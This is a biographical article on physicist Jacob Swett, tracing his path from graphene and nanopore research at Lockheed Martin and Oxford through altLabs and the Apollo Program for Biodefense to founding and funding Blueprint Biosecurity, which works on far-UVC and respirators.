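# Jacob Swett: career and the founding of Blueprint Biosecurity

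## From physics to nanotechnology: Missouri State, Lockheed Martin and Oxford

Jacob (Jake) Swett is a physicist and nanotechnologist. He is the founder and executive director of Blueprint Biosecurity, a Washington nonprofit that develops and funds defences against pandemics. Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand harmful outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Catastrophic biological risk is a narrower term for the risk of an outbreak at least on the scale of COVID-19, including one caused by an engineered pathogen. COVID-19 led to an estimated 15 to 25 million excess deaths, according to *Jake Swett*, an undated Roots of Progress profile written largely in the first person. Blueprint works mainly on far-UVC (ultraviolet light that inactivates germs and that the outer layers of skin largely absorb), reusable respirators for essential workers, and glycol vapours,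 which may be able to disinfect indoor air.

Growing up, Swett wanted to be an astrophysicist, which led him to get a physics degree and then to join the aerospace company Lockheed Martin.

### Missouri State

In December 2009 Swett was a third-year student at Missouri State University, majoring in physics, applied mathematics and German and minoring in astronomy, computer science and environmental physics technology. He seems to have dropped the computer science minor, since the university's alumni page, *Jacob Swett* (2016), lists only the other two minors with the three majors. According to the page, he graduated in 2012.

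German disappears from Swett's later biographies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published two profiles of him. The older, *Jacob Swett*, lists a Bachelor of Arts in German and two Bachelors of Science, while the newer, *Jake Swett*, lists only physics and applied mathematics. There is no reason to doubt the German degree, which presumably stopped being relevant. In 2016, Swett told the university that his language courses had influenced how he approached research problems.

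He also spent a lot of time on student politics. As a member of the student government's academic affairs committee in 2008–2009, he worked with the university to set up an astrophysics major, according to Missouri State University's *March Student Spotlight Jacob Swett* (2011). He took office as student body president on 4 May 2010. In an interview from that time, Missouri State University's *The Standard and Student Body President Jacob Swett*, he described the job as reporting to the university's governors on students' behalf and corresponding with government officials about student matters. This work had little to do with pandemic policy, but it shows that he was interested in public affairs well before COVID-19.

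### Lockheed Martin and the desalination membrane

Swett's start date at Lockheed Martin is unknown, but he was probably working there by early 2014. The earliest patent application in his name on Trea's *Jacob L. Swett*, a patent database page, was published in August 2015, and US applications are normally published about 18 months after the first filing. In February 2016 he was a research scientist at Lockheed Martin Space Systems, on a team looking for uses of nanotechnology in health care. Later profiles place the job at the company's Advanced Technology Center, and the older Institute for Progress profile puts it in Palo Alto, California.

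The material was graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. An intact sheet lets almost nothing through, but one with holes of the right size should block larger particles while letting water pass easily, because the sheet is so thin. In March 2013 Lockheed Martin (2013) announced such a membrane under the name Perforene. Its holes measured one nanometre or less, small enough to stop dissolved salt ions, and the company promised desalination at "a fraction of the cost" of reverse osmosis, the standard method, which forces seawater through a membrane under pressure. Lockheed was still developing ways to make the material at scale and looking for commercial partners.

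Swett writes in the Roots of Progress profile that he once worked on applying nanotechnology to a desalination membrane, and that "the technical solution worked" but was "100x too expensive to be practical". Even a cheap membrane might not have been enough, because he also found that water problems were often complicated questions of law and public policy, which fascinated him.

This may be an insider's verdict on Perforene, but Swett does not name the product, give a year, or say what he was comparing the cost with. Lockheed holds two patents titled "Perforated graphene deionization or desalination", issued in October 2016 and December 2017. Patent Leaderboard's *Shawn P. Fleming* lists the inventors as Fleming, John Stetson, Peter Bedworth and three others, but not Swett. Swett shared at least twelve other Lockheed patents with Bedworth, including one from April 2017 on separation membranes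 made from perforated graphene. He was therefore a close colleague of people behind the desalination patents, and probably a member of the same programme, but the patents do not show that he invented Lockheed's desalination membrane.

Another hint that price became a problem is that Lockheed Martin later told customers, on its product page *Perforene Graphene Membrane*, that its membranes were "probably more affordable than you think". By then it was offering them for many uses, including dialysis, protein separation and virus removal.

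Swett's own patents also lean towards medicine. Trea lists 17 patents granted to Lockheed between October 2015 and April 2021 that name him as an inventor. Several cover manufacturing methods, such as lifting graphene off the metal on which it grows, perforating several layers at once by bombarding them with ions, and monitoring defects as they form or heal. Others concern membranes for cleaning the blood of kidney patients, and one, from May 2019, covers a method of molecular sequencing. A 2021 biographical note describes his industrial research as work on graphene membranes for separation and for immunoisolation, which means enclosing transplanted cells so that nutrients reach them but the immune system does not. The patents show that Lockheed thought the ideas were new and worth protecting, but neither they nor the note shows that a product reached patients.

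### Breakthrough Starshot

Swett kept some interest in astronomy. The older Institute for Progress profile describes him as a member of the advisory board of Breakthrough Starshot, a research programme on very small, very fast spacecraft with sails pushed by a beam of light. His expertise in ultra-thin materials would have been useful for the sail. Breakthrough Initiatives' *Research* describes the programme's first stage as a proof of concept, with grants for outside researchers.

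The membership is hard to confirm. In January 2026 Swett was not on the programme's list of leaders and advisers, Breakthrough Initiatives' *Starshot Leaders*. That list still included the physicist Freeman Dyson, who died in 2020, so the programme does not seem to remove former members reliably. Perhaps Swett sat on a smaller committee that the list leaves out. For now the claim rests on one profile, which gives no dates, and the newer profiles do not repeat it.

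### Oxford and the sensing of single molecules

Swett moved from Lockheed to a doctorate at the University of Oxford between February 2016, when the alumni page still listed him at the company, and July 2017, when *Graphene nanoelectrodes for biomolecular sensing* (Puczkarski, Swett and Mol, 2017) gave his address as Oxford's Department of Materials. He may have kept some tie to Lockheed, since the older Institute for Progress profile describes him as both a doctoral candidate and a senior research scientist there. The title of his thesis and the date of his degree are unknown. According to the biographical note in *In situ solid-state nanopore fabrication* (Fried, Swett and colleagues, 2021), a review of ways to make very small holes, his thesis research covered an imaging technique for electron microscopes and a form of dielectrophoresis, in which an uneven electric field pulls on particles.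 He did this work with partners at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Imperial College London.

Most of this research aimed to detect single molecules electrically. The simplest device for this is a nanopore, a hole a few nanometres wide in a thin membrane between two chambers of salt solution. A voltage across the membrane drives ions through the hole, producing a small, steady current. A molecule passing through the hole, such as a strand of DNA, disturbs the flow of ions and changes the current. The size and duration of the change carry information about the molecule's size and charge and how it interacts with the wall of the pore. As Fried and colleagues explain, the signal is generally strongest when the hole is only slightly wider than the molecule, which is why researchers put so much effort into making pores of exactly the right diameter.

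Electrical noise hides very fast events in nanopores, and it is difficult to fit many pores on a chip because each needs its own sealed-off fluid to keep its signal from blurring into its neighbours'.

A nanogap avoids this problem by measuring the current between two electrodes about a nanometre apart. Electrons can cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, and the current is very sensitive to the gap's width and what is in it. In a vacuum, the current falls roughly tenfold for every extra tenth of a nanometre. A molecule that enters the gap changes the current, and different molecules may change it in recognisably different ways. Because the signal comes from the electrodes and not from the surrounding fluid, many gaps can in principle share one chamber.

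In a 2018 conference abstract, *Towards a Graphene Nanoelectrode Single-Molecule Biosensor Utilizing Quantum Tunneling*, Swett and Mol described a device with a graphene nanogap directly above an aperture in a silicon nitride membrane, so that a molecule would pass through both and give two readings at once. They cut the aperture with an ion beam and made the gap by electroburning, which means driving current through a narrow strip of graphene until its thinnest part burns away, then cutting the voltage before the damage spreads. Features under ten nanometres had to line up across several layers. Swett and Mol reported progress in fabrication and promised first measurements, but gave none in the abstract. They listed rapid diagnostics among the possible uses, two years before COVID-19 made that a common goal.

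Fried, Swett and colleagues (2021) addressed the difficulty of aligning a pore with its electrodes in *Localised Solid-State Nanopore Fabrication via Controlled Breakdown using On-Chip Electrodes*. Controlled breakdown is a cheap way to make a nanopore by raising the voltage across a membrane until the material gives way at one point. That point is arbitrary, however, and a second attempt on the same membrane widens the first hole. The team put eight metal electrodes on a silicon nitride membrane and applied the voltage through one electrode at a time, with everything else at zero, so that the strong field stayed local.

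To locate the holes, they put calcium ions on one side of the membrane and a dye that glows when it binds calcium on the other. Light appeared only at the four electrodes they had used. Tests on six more single-pore devices gave diameters between 1 and 10 nanometres. That is a wide range when the pore should fit the molecule, and the method did not directly measure the diameter while the hole was forming.

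A second experiment used heat to control where the pore formed. The membrane's breakdown voltage fell by about 0.109 volts for each degree Celsius of warming, so a spot 50 degrees hotter than its surroundings should break down at a voltage more than 5 volts lower. Fried and colleagues therefore ran a current through a gold strip with a narrow section, where it heated up most, and in several devices the pore formed there. But the breakdown also severed the strip, so it no longer conducted from one side to the other.

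Such failures are hard to locate because a one-atom-thick sheet of graphene is almost invisible in an ordinary electron microscope image when it lies on a much thicker support. The imaging half of Swett's thesis dealt with this problem, and he was joint first author of the resulting paper. Dyck, Swett and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Conductance and Switching Behavior of Graphene Devices In Situ*, scanned an electron beam across graphene devices on a membrane 20 nanometres thick. The beam knocks electrons out of whatever it hits. If that spot has a conducting path to an amplifier, electrons flow in to replace them, and the amplifier registers a tiny current. An isolated spot gives no lasting signal. Plotting the current against the beam's position produces a map of which parts of the device are electrically connected.

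The ordinary image of one dead device showed no sign of the fault. The team connected each half to the amplifier in turn, with the other half grounded, and overlaid the two maps. The break lay along the edge of a metal contact, where it would have been very hard to find by other means. They then burned a narrow graphene strip, much as one does to make a nanogap, and watched it under the beam. The signal jumped back and forth between two levels, which meant that the structure's conductance was switching. Dyck and colleagues could not establish why, but possible causes included charge building up in the support and changes in voltage on the leads. They warned other laboratories that routine imaging may alter a delicate device just by moving charge around in it.

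These results concern making and inspecting parts, and a diagnostic test needs much more, but they connect fairly directly to Swett's later interests. A sensor that reads individual molecules could in principle find a pathogen that is scarce in a sample, and dielectrophoresis can help by drawing the few molecules towards the pore. Patent Leaderboard's *Jacob L. Swett* includes a May 2025 patent for a single-molecule electronic sequence detector. Its inventors include Stuart Lindsay. In 2018, Swett and Mol had cited his work on recognising molecules by tunnelling.

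Sources give different totals for Swett's publications. The newer Institute for Progress profile, as of July 2026, credits him with contributions to "more than 60 articles and patents". *Jacob Swett (Jake)*, a MATS profile for a research mentoring programme, put the figure at "over 70" in May 2026. Neither profile lists them. The patent databases together show 18 granted patents, and Trea has another 25 published applications. Many of those applications are earlier versions of the same inventions, so the total could vary a lot with the counting method.

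### Leaving academia

Swett writes that he "quickly realized" academia was not for him. His doctorate had given him new tools, and he wanted to use them on a bigger problem. He thought academia lacked the incentives and opportunities to apply technology to large practical problems, many of which were too big for a single laboratory.

He wrote this after founding Blueprint, when it made a convenient backstory, so it calls for some caution. The older Institute for Progress profile supports it, though. Its main text dates from when he was still a doctoral candidate, and it already describes him as driven to get technology out of academic and industrial laboratories and into use, above all technology that could reduce biological threats. By then he had also co-founded altLabs, a research nonprofit for biosecurity technologies. The complaint about incentives also fits the desalination project,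 where by his account the science had worked but the membrane was still of no practical use. That work was at Lockheed, so he had seen the gap between a working device and a useful one in industry as well as in academia.

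## Entering biosecurity: fellowships, altLabs and the Apollo Program for Biodefense

Swett was already a biosecurity fellow in 2019. In May of that year, seven months before the first known cases of COVID-19, a biosecurity nonprofit he co-founded won a grant of more than $400,000. In the Roots of Progress profile, however, he traces his work on preventing pandemics to COVID-19, writing that when the pandemic struck he felt inspired to use his expertise on a huge practical problem. He then got the chance to lead the Apollo Program for Biodefense, a plan for a national technology programme against pandemics.

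He probably just shortened the story. He had encountered biosecurity before COVID-19, but the pandemic may well have made it his main occupation and moved him from laboratory tools towards national policy.

### The fellowships

Swett's only fellowship with a firm date is Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity, a programme for graduate students and professionals. According to the alumni list in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship*, he joined the class of 2019 from Oxford, with 29 others. The programme is part-time, with two workshops and a symposium over ten months, so he could take part during his doctorate.

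The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Class of 2018 Yearbook* (2018) gives an idea of what the short fellowship involved, although Swett was not in that class. Fellows received briefings from National Security Council staff at the White House and visited the Department of Health and Human Services. In the autumn they went to Oxford, where they discussed biosecurity strategy and toured Oxford Nanopore Technologies, a company that reads DNA with nanopores.

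Some of those introductions seem to have mattered. Swett's classmate Ethan Alley worked with him on tracing engineered DNA, and another classmate, Anastasia Lambrou, helped with the research for the Apollo Program. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a 2018 fellow then at Oxford, later worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he handled a grant to Swett's nonprofit. Open Philanthropy had also funded the fellowship programme in 2018.

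The newer Institute for Progress profile adds fellowships with the Foresight Institute, which promotes research on emerging technologies, and the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank. The older profile mentions only the Johns Hopkins fellowship, so the other two may have come later, though he could also have left them out. The newer profile dates neither, and Foresight Institute's *People / Jacob Swett* gives no year for the Foresight fellowship. That page does list his interests, including new sequencing technologies and pathogen surveillance, and a recorded talk, "There's Plenty of Room in the Middle".

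### altLabs

The nonprofit was altLabs (Altruistic Technology Labs) of Berkeley, California. Good Ventures' *Altruistic Technology Labs — Work on Biological Risk Prevention* dates its first grant, of $440,525, to May 2019. Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, described altLabs as a new organisation that would use the money to hire its first staff. altLabs planned to work mainly on using machine learning to attribute engineered DNA to its makers and on diagnostics that could detect a broad range of infectious diseases. The diagnostics research was close to Swett's doctoral work on sensing single molecules.

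Swett's profiles describe him as a co-founder of altLabs but do not name the others. Alley is a likely candidate because he led the group's early research on attribution and later handled correspondence about it from an altLabs address, but this does not establish that he was a founder.

In December 2020 altLabs received another $250,000 for strategic planning, according to Open Philanthropy's *Altruistic Technology Labs — Planning Grant*. The outcome of the planning is unclear. altLabs still appeared as an affiliation on a paper in November 2022, but Swett's newer Institute for Progress profile describes his involvement as past. The organization may have closed or only stopped taking on projects. The outcome of its diagnostics work is also unknown, so the case for altLabs' achievements rests mostly on work attributed to it.

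### The Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge

Swett co-authored *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which used the history of the 2001 anthrax attacks to argue for better attribution tools. Attribution became a prominent problem after the attacks. Investigators spent nearly a decade and $100 million on the case, but the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

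Their method works because genetic engineers can usually reach the same result in several ways. Their training, habits and available materials influence which way they choose, and these choices leave a kind of signature in the DNA. A machine-learning model trained on many sequences from known laboratories can estimate which laboratory designed an unfamiliar sequence. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis, Jordan, Relman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first such model, in 2018, was right 48% of the time. Alley and colleagues reached 70% among more than a thousand laboratories.

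In 2020 altLabs ran a public contest to identify which laboratory had engineered a piece of DNA, with partners including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2022) describe the task and the results in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*. The data came from Addgene, a large repository of plasmids, which are small DNA molecules commonly used in genetic engineering. The dataset contained 81,833 plasmids from 3,751 laboratories. The organisers grouped all laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids into one category, which left 1,314 possible answers. Teams trained their models on plasmids with known origins, then ranked the likely origins of plasmids whose labels the organisers had withheld. A prediction counted as a success if the right answer was among the team's first ten guesses.

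More than 1,200 people from 78 countries registered, and 299 teams submitted at least one entry. The organisers offered $30,000 in prizes for prediction and another $30,000 for a second track, in which judges assessed written reports on the methods. The winning team and a simple combination of the prizewinning models both did better than earlier methods:

| Method | Right on the first guess | Right within ten guesses |
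|---|---|---|
| Alley and colleagues (2020) | 70% | 85% |
| Pan-genome method without machine learning | 76% | 85% |
| Contest winner | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Prizewinning models combined | 83.1% | 95.1% |

The gain within ten guesses is about ten percentage points over any of the earlier methods. For the first guess, Crook and colleagues report that the winner beat earlier published methods by more than eleven points, which is true only if the pan-genome method is excluded. That method scored 76%, about six points below the winner.

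Ruling laboratories out may matter more to an investigator than a correct first guess. Crook and colleagues therefore measured how long a list of suspects had to be to include the right laboratory 95% or 99% of the time. At 95%, the list shrank from 311 laboratories with the best earlier model to 11 with the contest winner, which investigators could work through. At 99%, it shrank from 898 to 244 with the best single entry and 177 with the combined models, which is still a lot of laboratories.

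One prizewinner used no neural networks. Its model took 0.66 hours to train and run on an ordinary processor, while comparable neural networks needed more than 40 hours on graphics chips. However, the model was worse at ranking the right laboratory first.

Three of the four winning models were also badly overconfident or underconfident. If a model gives a laboratory a 90% chance, it should be right nine times out of ten, but these models' probabilities were off by an average of 23.5 percentage points. The contest did not penalise this. Investigators could make some use of the rankings, but should not have presented the probabilities as evidence.

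The shared category for small laboratories made the task slightly easier, since teams could always include it among their ten guesses, but this raised the leading teams' scores by only about 0.7 points. A much larger problem is that Addgene is a tidy collection of similar sequences whose makers are openly named. A real investigation may involve a different kind of organism or a designer who has never published anything, and a model cannot identify a laboratory that is not among its possible answers. The winning models also could not determine whether a sequence was engineered at all, as the organisers acknowledged in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *New Algorithms Developed to Attribute Origins of Genetically Engineered DNA* (2021).

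Swett is eighth of the eleven authors on the contest paper, which confirms that he took part but not that he led. William Bradshaw was more visible as competition director, as was Alley, whose altLabs address is given for correspondence in the preprint, *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (2021). *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, still cites the contest's 81.9% result as evidence that attribution is promising.

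### The biosensor start-up

Swett was also chief technology officer and vice president of an early-stage company that aimed to make new biosensors by combining semiconductor electronics with synthetic biology. The newer Institute for Progress profile lists this job but does not name the company or give dates. The older profile does not mention it, so he may have started it after finishing his doctorate. The work resembles the single-molecule detector in his May 2025 patent, but that is not enough to identify the company. It is unclear whether the company ever sold a sensor.

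### The Apollo Program for Biodefense

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a private body of former officials and politicians, established in 2014 to recommend improvements to US defences against biological threats. Former senator Joseph Lieberman and former secretary of homeland security Tom Ridge chaired it when it published *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* in January 2021. The proposed program's goal was to end the era of pandemic threats by 2030. The Commission argued that pandemics were avoidable even if outbreaks were inevitable.

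The name refers to the Moon landing, and the Commission argued that ending pandemics was more achievable in 2021 than landing on the Moon had been in 1961. The comparison is a bit generous, because success would be harder to confirm than it was for the Moon landing, since a decade without a pandemic might just be luck. The Commission acknowledged that its programme would need several technological advances instead of one, and that the country would also need more than technology, including stronger public health systems.

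The most ambitious version of the programme would cost about $10 billion a year. The Commission compared this with an estimate that COVID-19 would cost the United States more than $16 trillion. Ten years would cost about $100 billion, or about 0.6% of that loss. On these figures, a 1-in-160 chance of preventing one pandemic of the same size would justify the expense. The Commission did not divide the money among technologies, so it is hard to check whether $10 billion a year would pay for all of them.

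There were four recommendations:

- The administration and Congress should carry out the Commission's 2015 plan, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense*.
- The administration should write a national science and technology strategy for biodefense, with a senior White House official in charge of the programme.
- The government should put the programme's spending in a single budget covering all the agencies involved.
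- Congress should provide funding for several years at a time, so that money would not dry up once the latest crisis had passed.

The Commission then listed fifteen technology priorities. Four concern medicines: vaccine candidates for at least one virus in each of the 25 viral families known to infect humans, drugs that work against several viruses, more flexible factories, and needle-free vaccines and drugs. Another four concern detection, including cheap rapid tests and handheld sequencing machines. The Commission particularly valued metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, because it can find a pathogen that nobody knew to look for. Three more concern collecting health data, watching for outbreaks and forecasting their spread.

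The remaining four priorities are better personal protective equipment, buildings that suppress the spread of germs, safer laboratories, and technologies to deter attackers. The Commission wanted reusable protective equipment that fitted properly. It pointed out that engineers already design buildings against fire and earthquakes but do little about pathogens. Cleaner air could protect people before anyone detected a threat, without requiring them to change their behaviour much. The deterrence priority included attribution, and the Commission cited the 2020 paper Swett co-wrote.

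To choose the priorities, the Commission reviewed earlier research and government programmes, interviewed 66 experts and held four online roundtables in September 2020. By its count, more than 125 experts contributed in all. Its staff then compared the suggestions and selected those that seemed most promising. They used no statistical method, did not see classified material, and worked within time limits set by the funding. The list is therefore a considered expert judgement, and no calculation shows that these fifteen priorities would save more lives than another fifteen.

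Swett remembers the plan as a roadmap for technologies like far-UVC. It calls for air filtration and sterilisation, self-sterilising surfaces and better airflow, but never mentions far-UVC by name. The emphasis on far-UVC seems to have come later.

### Who led it

Swett writes that he had the opportunity to "lead" the Apollo Program. The newer Institute for Progress profile calls him a consultant to the Commission. The MATS profile credits him with shaping the programme and says his guidance "anchored" the report.

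The report's credits suggest that Swett had a large role in it. The Commission did not list him among its commissioners or its four staff members, but after a general thank-you to experts, the acknowledgements named him first and praised his "leadership". The Commission then thanked eleven other people for finding the information and expertise it needed. At least two of them, Shelly Holland and Andrew Bo Liu, had also worked with Swett on attribution. Fifteen months later, in *The Athena Agenda* (2022), the Commission again commended his leadership and his "tireless efforts".

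So he was probably an outside consultant who led the research, while the Commission made the final decisions and put its name to them. "Leading the Apollo Program" can wrongly suggest that Swett ran a $10 billion operation, when the programme was only a proposal. The acknowledgements also help to date his doctorate. In January 2021 the Commission called several other contributors "Dr." but not Swett, and by April 2022 it was using the title for him too.

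### What governments took up

Swett says he went on to found Blueprint Biosecurity because little progress had followed on the report's ideas. The clearest sign of uptake came in September 2021, when the Biden administration produced the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense commended it as a bold investment in the ability to respond to future threats. The plan at least partly met the call for a national strategy, but it still needed money from Congress, and the Commission's praise does not show that any of the fifteen technologies got what it needed.

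Before the report, Congress had given the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention $500 million to modernise public health data, and the government's COVID-19 vaccine programme had advanced several of the vaccine technologies on the list, so neither can be credited to the Apollo Program.

In April 2022 the Commission published *The Athena Agenda* to advance the programme. It revisited all fifteen priorities, this time naming the government bodies that should be responsible for each. This suggests that the Commission considered none of them finished, and perhaps that the first report had left too much doubt about who should act. In February 2023 the Commission's executive director, Asha George, was still presenting the agenda to Congress. Her testimony recommended sequencing, surveillance, forecasting and laboratory safety to help investigate the origins of pandemics (George, 2023).

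The requests for a single budget and multi-year funding are harder to trace. More than five years after the 2015 plan, the Commission was still recommending that it be carried out, which shows how slowly such advice can be acted on. The Commission issued a new *National Blueprint for Biodefense* in 2024 with 36 recommendations, and the Atlantic Council's *About the commission* proposes congressional hearings on all of them. At the Commission's April 2026 meeting, participants raised concerns about recent reductions in research funding and global health work, according to the Alumni Association of the University of Michigan's *National Biodefense Leaders Call for Coordination and Stable Public Health Support* (2026).

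## Founding Blueprint Biosecurity: purpose, people and money

Swett founded Blueprint Biosecurity in 2023, at least two years after the Apollo Program report came out, although MATS says he did so "directly after" his work on the program. In between, he probably worked on the follow-up report, *The Athena Agenda*, and perhaps at the biosensor start-up.

### Why a nonprofit

Swett had already ruled out academia. In the Roots of Progress profile, he says he started his own organisation because progress on the Apollo report was slow. He does not explain there why he chose a charity over a company or a government job, though some of his later remarks about far-UVC suggest a reason.

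A company would have trouble selling clean air because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. If a lamp in a restaurant stops a customer from catching flu, the customer, their employer and their family all benefit, but the restaurant gains very little. Swett told the podcast host Patrick McKenzie, in *Killing viruses with light, with Jacob Swett*, that the benefits of far-UVC are well above its costs in studies, but that one challenge is whether the buyer captures those benefits. Research has the same problem, because a company that paid for a large trial would also be helping its competitors. Buyers might also not trust a seller's own results.

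Government had already shown interest in the Apollo Program. According to Founders Pledge's *Blueprint Biosecurity*, a charity recommendation for entrepreneurs who donate part of their wealth, the president's former science adviser credited the report as an inspiration for the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan and an $88 billion budget request. That is a lot of influence for a commission report, but a budget request doesn't guarantee funding, and Swett seems to have been judging progress by what people built and installed. Far-UVC also didn't clearly fall under any government agency. Swett told McKenzie that no regulator decides whether it is safe and effective, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines.

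This is a reconstruction, and Swett may not have weighed the options this way in 2023. A nonprofit was also familiar to him because he had co-founded one before, and the funder that had paid for altLabs was willing to support him again.

### How Blueprint works

Blueprint starts by choosing a technology. On its programmes page, in a copy kept by the online reference site Longterm Wiki, Blueprint argues that societies have made great progress against diseases spread by water, food and insects, but still neglect tools against airborne disease. To show the danger, it cites an estimate that the Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected 125 million people within ten weeks of its identification.

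Blueprint separates collective protection, which makes buildings safer for everyone in them, from individual protection, which means respirators for critical workers. Some collective measures, such as far-UVC, are worth running every day because they would also reduce ordinary illness. Others suit only an emergency. Blueprint has studied glycol vapours mainly for emergency use.

The next step is an evidence review, in which staff read the existing research, interview experts and write up what they find. In February 2024, Blueprint's Richard Williamson was among those giving opening remarks at a two-day workshop on far-UVC, whose agenda is in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Evaluating the Health and Policy Implications of Far-UV Technology*. The workshop was meant to identify the remaining scientific questions and risks, which Blueprint also needed to know for its own review.

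The review leads to a roadmap, which the organisation calls a Blueprint and defines on its home page as "an actionable plan for safely speeding up the vetting and implementation" of a promising measure. It is intended for researchers, officials and philanthropists who might each take on part of the work.

Blueprint's far-UVC plan took nearly two years and hundreds of interviews, according to Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity*. Blueprint released a 266-page preprint in March 2025 and, according to the forum post *Exploring Far-UVC*, asked for comments before finishing it. The final version came out in June 2025, though Founders Pledge had expected it in autumn 2024.

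Blueprint then tries to fill the gaps by awarding research grants and persuading others to pay for studies. The steps overlap in practice. Blueprint was funding research on eye safety and indoor air chemistry in 2024, before it published its far-UVC roadmap. Starting early was probably sensible, because some safety studies take years, but it means the published roadmap did not guide the first grants.

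The last step is adoption, and Swett told McKenzie that he expects far-UVC to spread somewhat as fire safety did. Enthusiasts and organisations with a lot to lose from illness would buy it first, and their experience would add to the evidence. Once a large randomised trial has shown what the lamps achieve, insurers may start to reward their use. Later, building owners who ignore a proven measure might face lawsuits, and regulation would eventually bring in late adopters. In the meantime, Swett thinks supporters need to create something like FDA approval, because cautious companies want an authority to point to. Longterm Wiki's *Cause IQ — Blueprint Biosecurity 990*, which summarises Blueprint's tax filings, lists endorsements from trusted public health bodies among the far-UVC programme's goals.

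Blueprint picks a technology, reviews the evidence, pays for new studies and then promotes the result, so it has a reason to read the evidence favourably. Swett partly addresses this concern by publicly calling safety questions about far-UVC reasonable and by wanting long-term safety studies to start now so that the results arrive sooner. It would be more reassuring to see Blueprint drop a technology after looking into it. In March 2026 far-UVC, protective equipment and glycol vapours were all still on its list of programmes.

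### Founder and staff

For now, "founder" is the right word for Swett, because Roots of Progress, MATS and McKenzie all use it and none mentions a co-founder. The most likely co-founder would be Williamson, who must have begun work on the far-UVC roadmap at about the time Blueprint started. Swett told McKenzie that Williamson deserves much of the credit for the roadmap. This makes Williamson an early and important colleague, but not necessarily a co-founder.

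Blueprint grew from four employees in 2023 to ten in 2024 and about 16 in 2025. Longterm Wiki lists five people as its leadership:

- Swett is executive director.
- Siobhan Brenton, the chief operating officer, has more than seven years' experience in operations and finance and a master's degree in international public health from the University of New South Wales.
- Brian Renda, the far-UVC director, has a doctorate in cell and molecular biology from the University of Texas at Austin.
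- Victoria Slaughter, the PPE director, is a cell and molecular biologist with a master's degree in chemistry from the University of Central Florida.
- Sabah Ghulamali, the government affairs director, has worked on biosecurity policy for about a decade and has a master's degree in public health from Emory University.

Renda joined in June 2025 after almost nine years at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where he became director of corporate development and led complex acquisitions, according to The Org's *Brian Renda*. His experience is unusual for someone running a research programme, but useful if the job is to coordinate many laboratories and contracts. Earlier that year, Blueprint had advertised for a director of its far-UVC research programme, the post Renda filled, and a government affairs director, presumably the post Ghulamali filled.

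Williamson was a programme director in early 2024 but is now listed as a senior fellow, so he has probably handed over the daily management of far-UVC. Other staff include Sami Leonardo, the communications director, and Darryl Angel, a researcher with a doctorate in environmental engineering from Yale. Stephen Martin, a senior researcher, spent more than 28 years at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and its institute for occupational safety, which certifies respirators in the United States, so his experience suits the work on protective equipment. The staff list dates from late 2025 or early 2026, and some people may have left since.

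### The charity and its lobbying arm

Blueprint Biosecurity is a 501(c)(3) charity under the US tax code, according to Charity Navigator's *Blueprint Biosecurity*. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return the law limits how much the charity may lobby. Charity Navigator lacks the data to rate Blueprint, so the missing rating is not a criticism.

Blueprint Biosecurity Action is a separate organisation that lobbies the federal government. Advocacy groups often pair a charity with a second nonprofit under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby freely but cannot offer donors the same tax deduction. Blueprint Biosecurity Action probably follows this model, although its lobbying filings do not give its tax status.

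Action has been a client of the Washington firm Tarplin, Downs & Young since February 2025. In its third-quarter filing, Tarplin, Downs & Young (2025) reported $60,000 in income from Action for lobbying the House and Senate, and described the subjects only as "health care preparedness" and "federal budget issues". Action's lobbying had cost $170,000 by the end of September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki.

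A second firm, Cornerstone Government Affairs, was more specific. Its *Lobbying Registration* (2026), effective 1 February 2026, gives the purpose as finding and advancing policy and funding opportunities for respiratory protection and clean air technologies. Three of the five lobbyists it names used to work for the House or Senate appropriations committees, which decide how much federal agencies can spend. Action therefore seems to want public money at least as much as new rules.

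The Cause IQ summary describes Blueprint as a "subordinate organization" of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of mirror-image microbes. It does not explain the relationship, and the other profiles of Blueprint do not mention one. The label may reflect a technicality in the tax filings, so it is not enough to conclude that the Fund runs Blueprint.

### Where the money comes from

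Blueprint's main known funder is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Its first grant, of $50,000, went to what Open Philanthropy called "a new nonprofit". These are the awards attributed to named funders:

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $50,000 | General support |
| August 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $900,000 | General support |
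| 2024 | Vanguard Charitable | $250,000 | Unknown |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $78,000 | Unknown |
| Undated | Founders Pledge | $150,000 | Unknown |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $7,112,990 | Regranting |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $3,242,000 | Policy advocacy, shared with Action |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $6,400,000 | General support over two years |

The amount of the August 2023 award is the least certain. Open Philanthropy mentioned its "August 2023 support" when it announced the $900,000 grant, but didn't give an amount. This could be the $50,000. Longterm Wiki lists a separate $900,000 for 2023, but this may be an accidental duplicate of the 2024 grant, which was for the same sum.

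The evidence for the smaller awards is also thin. The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, comes from Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Blueprint Biosecurity*. Founders Pledge recommends Blueprint to donors but does not mention a grant of its own in the recommendation. Vanguard Charitable manages giving accounts for individual donors, so its name does little to identify who decided to give the $250,000.

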